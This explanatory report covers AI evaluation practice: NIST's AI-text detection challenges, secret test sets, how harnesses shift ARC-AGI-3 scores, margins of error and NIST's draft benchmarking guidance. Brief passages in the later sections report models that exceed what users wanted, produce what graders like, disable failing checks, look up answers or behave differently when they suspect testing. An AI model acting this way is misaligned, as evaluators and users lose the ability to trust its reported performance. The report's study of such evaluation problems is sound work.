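Submission 12 separated human from AI texts and gave mostly sensible scores. Submission 10 was nearly as good at ranking them, but its BrierN is what it would have got by scoring every human text at about 0.48. A teacher who ran honest pupils' essays through such a detector would repeatedly see nearly even odds of cheating. Submission 25 erred in the other direction and scored AI texts too low. Submission 15 scored every text at or near zero, so it looks flawless on the human texts but missed every summary by GPT-3.5.

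### What the pilot found

Some generators produced output that most detectors failed to flag, though others identified almost every generator's output. In the final round, the only detector one team submitted had an AUC of about 0.997 and a BrierN of 0.006 against more than twenty generator submissions and GPT-4.

At the other extreme, one pairing of detector and generator produced an AUC of 0.008. A detector that couldn't tell the texts apart would have scored about 0.5. This one separated them almost perfectly but labelled them the wrong way round, so reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.992. The generator's text was still easy to distinguish from human writing, even though the detector mislabelled it.

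Iyer and colleagues also conclude that detectors generally improved from round to round, because more of the later submissions had an AUC close to 1. The evidence for this is rather weak, because the rounds used different test sets and the number of outside detector teams fell from eleven to eight to six. The second test set contained all of the first, and the third reused 270 summaries from the second. Teams could also see their results and submit again. Some of the gain may therefore reflect familiarity with the test. Running the early and late detectors on one fresh set of summaries would have been a better check.

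The most serious of the pilot's acknowledged limitations is probably its strict division between human and AI authorship. It left out texts that people had written with AI help, such as a draft that a model had rephrased, which are the cases a teacher or editor is likely to argue about. The pilot also covered only summaries. Detectors may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the human ones, and the findings may not hold for other data. Submissions closed in January 2025, so the figures don't show how well current detectors work on text from current models.

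### The 2026 challenges

NIST ran further pilots in 2025. One, which opened in July, evaluated how well AI systems could test the correctness of basic Python programs. Code is easier to score than prose because a computer can run it. NIST also planned a pilot on detecting AI-generated images.

The 2026 text challenge adds a third role, "prompters", who write instructions that make a generator produce either an accurate text or a misleading one that people would believe. This is partly to supply data for training detectors. Detectors must still classify texts as AI-made or not, but must also predict each text's believability, meaning the share of the public that would accept its main message. NIST (2026) intends to check these predictions against human readers' judgments.

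In the pilot, teams ran their own systems and sent in the output, as at TREC. For 2026, generator and detector teams must hand over their software, and NIST will run it on a hidden test set, as it does with face recognition. The software normally has no network access, but NIST makes an exception for approved systems that call commercial models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini through a cloud service. Those systems have to send test material to another company's computers, so keeping it secret no longer depends on NIST alone.

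NIST defines success for generators in two conflicting ways. In the February plan, NIST wants generators to bring a detector's AUC close to 0.5 and its Brier score close to 0.25, the scores a detector gets by answering 0.5 every time (0.5² = 0.25 for the Brier score). NIST explains that fooling a detector completely is an artefact and does not show that a text resembles human writing. But on its *GenAI* page for the challenge, NIST counts any AUC of 0.5 or below as success, so the pilot's AUC of 0.008 would succeed under that rule and fail under the plan's.

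The two versions also score believability differently. The plan rewards detectors for giving misleading texts low scores, while the web page rewards scores that match what people believe. If the aim is to predict belief, a convincing lie should get a high score, so the web page's rule is better.

Neither the text challenge nor a separate one on image watermarks (hidden signals that can mark an image as AI-made) seems to have properly opened in October as scheduled. The text challenge's main phases were originally due to run from July to the end of October, but NIST later moved the trial run to September and October and left the main phases without dates. In late October, NIST listed both challenges as ongoing, with October launches, but said on the same page that trial submissions for the text challenge and the evaluation plan for the watermark challenge would be "available soon". NIST also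 described GenAI there as a "super intelligence" programme, which reflects a change in official vocabulary and does not mean that the systems have become more capable. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that a September order made it the government's preferred term for AI.

Academic researchers run similar contests, but comparing results across them takes care. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* also reports AUC and Brier scores, and one of its baseline detectors has an AUC of 0.996 and a Brier score of 0.951. By NIST's definition, that Brier score would mean the detector was confidently wrong about nearly everything. Its other results show it was nearly always right, so PAN must be reporting an inverted Brier score, with 1 as the best.

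### Contamination and secret tests

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, is a particular problem for generative AI. Developers train large models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are available. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions in some subject and has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It gets that 30% right, plus 60% of the remaining 70%, and scores 72%. A better model that can solve 65% but has never seen the test will appear worse. Running both under the same protocol would not reveal the problem, and the developers may not know about it.

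In response, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Data providers give NIST an unpublished data set and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs every model on the same secret items. This also allows testing on data too sensitive to publish. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

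The first three tests are for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the tasks, and *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of the one model tested at launch. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Field | Task | Trials | Metric | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Give the probabilities that an image shows one quantum dot (a tiny structure that can hold single electrons), two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
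| Genomics | Decide whether software has correctly identified a set of genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted error cost | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The genomics score is worse than chance. The metric averages the rates of false alarms and misses, so a model that guessed at random or always answered "yes" would get about 0.5. The public safety score can't be compared with the genomics score, although it looks far better, because the public safety test weights false alarms and misses unequally.

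All three tests use closed questions. The models could write an essay about each image, but NIST asks only for a yes, a no or a few probabilities, which it can check against an answer key. NIST can therefore use the method of the face recognition tests on generative models, but the tests leave out most of what people use these models for. An AITE score will not show, for example, whether a model can explain a genetic variant clearly to a doctor.

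AITE has so far been more of a demonstration than a comparison. The evaluation period began in August 2026, but the results that month still covered only "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. NIST (2026) promises in its road map to identify models by name, but it has not named this one. Over four phases, NIST will accept a very limited number of extra tests and models while it works out the process, then a small number, then a large number, and will then keep expanding. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks, but the phases have no dates and depend on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part. Participation is voluntary and NIST publishes the results, so a company that expects to do badly can choose not to take part.

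### The price of secrecy

Keeping test items secret guards against contamination, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. If the experts mislabelled some of the quantum dot images, a model that classified those images correctly would be marked wrong, and its developer could not point to the faulty items. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the public safety frames are typical of what an emergency service sees or unusually easy. And they cannot run old and new models on the same data, as search researchers did with the first TREC collection.

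How much this matters depends on what else is secret. NIST (2026) has published a specification for the genomics test, including the task, the metric and the scientist responsible, so outsiders can at least criticise the design. They have less information about a separate White House framework for voluntary AI testing. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration withheld key documents about that framework from the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

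Keeping test items secret seems worth the drawbacks when comparing models that have trained on much of the web, provided that only the items are secret. NIST could reduce the drawbacks by letting an independent laboratory audit the labels, or by publishing old items once it has replaced them. For the 2026 text challenge, NIST plans to give teams a labelled set of practice examples, but it reserves the right never to release the full test set.

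## When does a benchmark score support a wider claim?

Keeping test items secret, as NIST does in AITE, protects a score from memorised answers. The score still depends on how the tester runs the model. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, is an example. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a model sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The metric compares the number of moves the model needs on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

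OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one setup and 70.3% in another. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the task to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with later ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

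| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given |

Comparing each model's highest figure puts GPT-6.2 Astra about 19 points ahead of Fable, but Fable leads by 11 on the standard harness. Reports in November gave Fable 79%, which doesn't change the order. The size of a lead clearly depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini by 20.5 points in one column and 2.5 in the other. These results don't prove that the ranking also depends on the harness, because Fable might also reach 100% with an adapter.

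The effects are even larger for older models. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it tripled GPT-5.6's scores by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Some of the gain may come from reruns, since the team repeated any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

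ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, while the adapter tests what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. OpenAI put the 99.9% adapter score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. That score is a reasonable guide for a customer who will use those features, but a poor basis for comparison with a competitor's result on the standard harness.

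### What the games measure

Even if every company agreed on a harness, people would still disagree about what a perfect score means. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had recruited the human players, about 500 of them, from the general public. ARC Prize calls this result a milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

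Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* against treating a test as a measure of general ability. Any data set contains only what somebody chose to collect, so a higher score is evidence about performance on that material. Yet researchers had come to treat benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of vision and language understanding in general. Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, along with other methods such as audits and error analysis.

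*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) found that the problem remained four years later. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure concepts, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that lack a clear, agreed definition, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some also mixed different skills. For example, if a logic puzzle requires an answer in an awkward format, a model can solve the puzzle but score zero for logic because it got the format wrong.

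"Alignment" can mean several things, so a high score for it is easy to misread. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 37.6% on alignment in a benchmark called GDPx, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes this result but considers the model "pretty misaligned". He says it often goes beyond what the user wanted and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. His judgement is informal, and the benchmark may well be right about permissions and privacy, but asking before acting on insurance tasks is not enough to show that a model is aligned.

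### Do rankings survive?

Benchmarks can rank models correctly even when their scores don't carry over to new data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and a gain on the old images went with a somewhat larger gain on the new ones. So researchers had not simply learned to exploit the original test's quirks over years of competing on it.

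Hardt (2025) builds on such results in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* and treats rankings, rather than scores, as the main thing a benchmark can provide. He recognises that language models make this harder. Most ImageNet competitors trained on the same photographs, whereas language model developers each pick their own data, and some prepare for a particular kind of test much more than others do. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to remove that advantage by giving 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much better.

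This is good evidence that benchmarks reflect real differences in model quality. However, it comes from models that were given extra training, and customers usually buy models without it. A ranking is enough for choosing among products, but a hospital deciding whether to use any of them also needs to know whether the best one is good enough. That depends on its absolute level of performance, which Recht and colleagues found to be the fragile part of a benchmark result.

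### These questions, or all questions like them

Even a narrow claim needs a margin of error, and the right margin depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, separates two quantities that testers often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential questions similar to them.

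If a model always gets 140 of a benchmark's 200 items right, always gets 20 wrong and gets each of the other 40 right half the time, its expected accuracy is (140 + 20)/200, or 80%. When the tester reruns the benchmark, only the results on those 40 items can change. Each contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the number of right answers has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2 items, or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard deviation, or about 3.1 percentage points.

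For the wider claim, the tester also has to allow for the choice of items, since a different set of 200 might have included more items that the model always gets wrong. The model answers a randomly chosen item correctly with a probability of 0.8, so the variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which makes the 95% margin of error 5.5 points.

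| 95% margin, in percentage points | One trial per item | Ten trials per item |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Generalized accuracy | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Running each item ten times removes most of the random error caused by inconsistent answers, but none of the error caused by the choice of items. Of the variance of 0.16, 0.05 comes from inconsistent answers and falls to 0.005 with ten trials. The other 0.11 comes from differences between items, so even infinitely many trials would leave a margin of 4.6 points. A tester who wants to make the wider claim should therefore add more items. Running 800 items once each would reduce the margin to 2.8 points and take 1,200 fewer runs than the current 2,000.

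The usual shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. With one trial per item, this gives 5.5 points, which is correct for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of questions. A tester with one trial per item can't calculate the 3.1 figure, because the results don't show whether the model would answer an item correctly every time or got it right by luck.

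Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical technique used routinely in other fields but rarely in AI testing. In a simple version, each AI system has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *d*, and the chance *p* of a right answer is given by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and when ability exceeds difficulty by 2, it is about 88%. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, so a tester can use results on the benchmark's questions to estimate performance on similar ones.

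The technique was tested on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower margins of error. It requires more assumptions about the data than averaging does, though it offers some ways to check them.

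It also produced information that an average hides. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each penguin question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more between penguin questions. A developer could look for what the difficult penguin questions have in common. This approach is less promising for the logic questions, because a model keeps changing its answer to the same question.

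Margins of error support a fairly modest extension of the claim, to "similar questions". Even that description is loose, because benchmark makers seldom draw their items at random from a defined population. The margins also don't account for the test setup. A tester could have reported GPT-6.2 Astra's score on either ARC-AGI-3 harness with a small margin of error, and switching to the other harness would still have changed the score by 30 points.

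### NIST's draft practices

NIST published AI 800-2, its draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, in January 2026. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run tests, but also for people who use the results, such as software buyers. Comments closed on 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on the draft. The network still linked to the initial version then, and NIST does not appear to have published a final one since.

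The first of the draft's three stages is to define the objective and select benchmarks to meet it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* breaks this into steps for outside evaluators, who should decide why they are testing, define the ability they want to measure and state what the definition leaves out. They should then explain why the chosen tasks are evidence of that ability, much as Bean and colleagues had asked. The network also warns that deciding to automate scoring can steer evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily.

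The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups think the worst mistakes happen at this first stage. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on the alliance's test of whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different houses. A carefully run evaluation can miss such discrimination if nobody included it in the objective. The groups asked NIST to recommend testing for it wherever systems affect housing, lending, jobs or similar matters, and to support new benchmarks in those fields. They also wanted human review and monitoring after deployment. In NFHA's test, people reading the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

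Some of these requests use the word "require", which fits badly with voluntary guidance. But the underlying point is sound, and it applies well beyond civil rights.

The second stage is running the test. NIST wants the protocol to allow fair comparisons, reflect real use, control costs and, in some cases, bring out a model's best performance. These aims conflict, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show. The network sensibly recommends that evaluators always score outputs in the same way, but decide whether to give every model the same prompts and settings based on the question they want to answer. A prompt that suits one model may reveal little about what another can do.

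A tester who tunes the prompts can also end up fitting them to the test. The network therefore advises evaluators to set aside 2 to 5 items for initial experiments, use 70% to 80% for tuning and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and on a small benchmark they leave few items for the final score. With 50 of the 200 items in the earlier example left, the margin for the wider claim would grow from 5.5 points to about 11.

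Evaluators also have to read the records of what the models did. Some models find the answers online or disable the checks that their code is failing, which earns them points without doing the task. Others may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The network notes that a model may have noticed it is being tested even if it never says so. A commercial provider can also run a model in a degraded form, so that the score reflects the provider's configuration as much as the model.

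### What a report should disclose

At the third stage, analysis and reporting, the draft would give readers much more than a headline score. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it covers:

- the settings of the evaluation protocol;
- results for individual items as well as averages, which NIST asks testers to "consider reporting";
- statistical uncertainty, with a warning that factors such as prompt format may fall outside it;
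- transcripts, the full records of what a model received and did, which NIST describes as an emerging practice;
- claims with suitable qualifications.

With these, an outsider could find a mislabelled item or notice that two scores came from different setups. A tester who keeps the test set secret would have to withhold some of this information. The network's version adds the model's exact version, its provider and the version of the test code. Without these details, nobody may be able to repeat the test a year later. However, it doesn't cover the interpretation of results, where many of the unsupported claims arise.

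### Accurate but unreliable

The Princeton researchers' main complaint is that the draft concentrates on capability and says too little about reliability. This matters most for agents, AI systems that take actions to carry out tasks, such as issuing a refund. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. One always completes the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 30, so its owner can send those 30 to a person. The other has a 70% chance of success on every task, so it will complete a given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and nobody can tell in advance which attempt will fail.

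The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Their twelve metrics cover consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it handles faults and rephrased instructions), predictability (whether its confidence matches its success) and safety (how much damage its failures do). Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

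Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability, a combination of the first three properties, improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. The models are also at least a year old, so the result may not hold for current ones. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that reliability automatically improves with capability, and an accuracy score from a single run cannot show whether a model is reliable.

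Testing for reliability makes some familiar problems worse. The researchers found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, which made agents that were confident and right look overconfident. When they used only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. They also checked transcripts for rule violations, which final accuracy scores would not have revealed, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common.

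The Princeton researchers recommend that NIST make repeated runs a basic part of the protocol, while NIST's draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. NIST's position is reasonable for a quiz, where people usually want to know the average, but the researchers have the stronger case for an agent with access to customers' money. They suggest that 90% accuracy may be adequate when a person checks the work but inadequate when the agent acts alone. At 1,000 refunds a day, that accuracy would mean 100 failures, and whether a business could tolerate them depends on whether the agent sends too little money, sends too much or only fills in the form badly.
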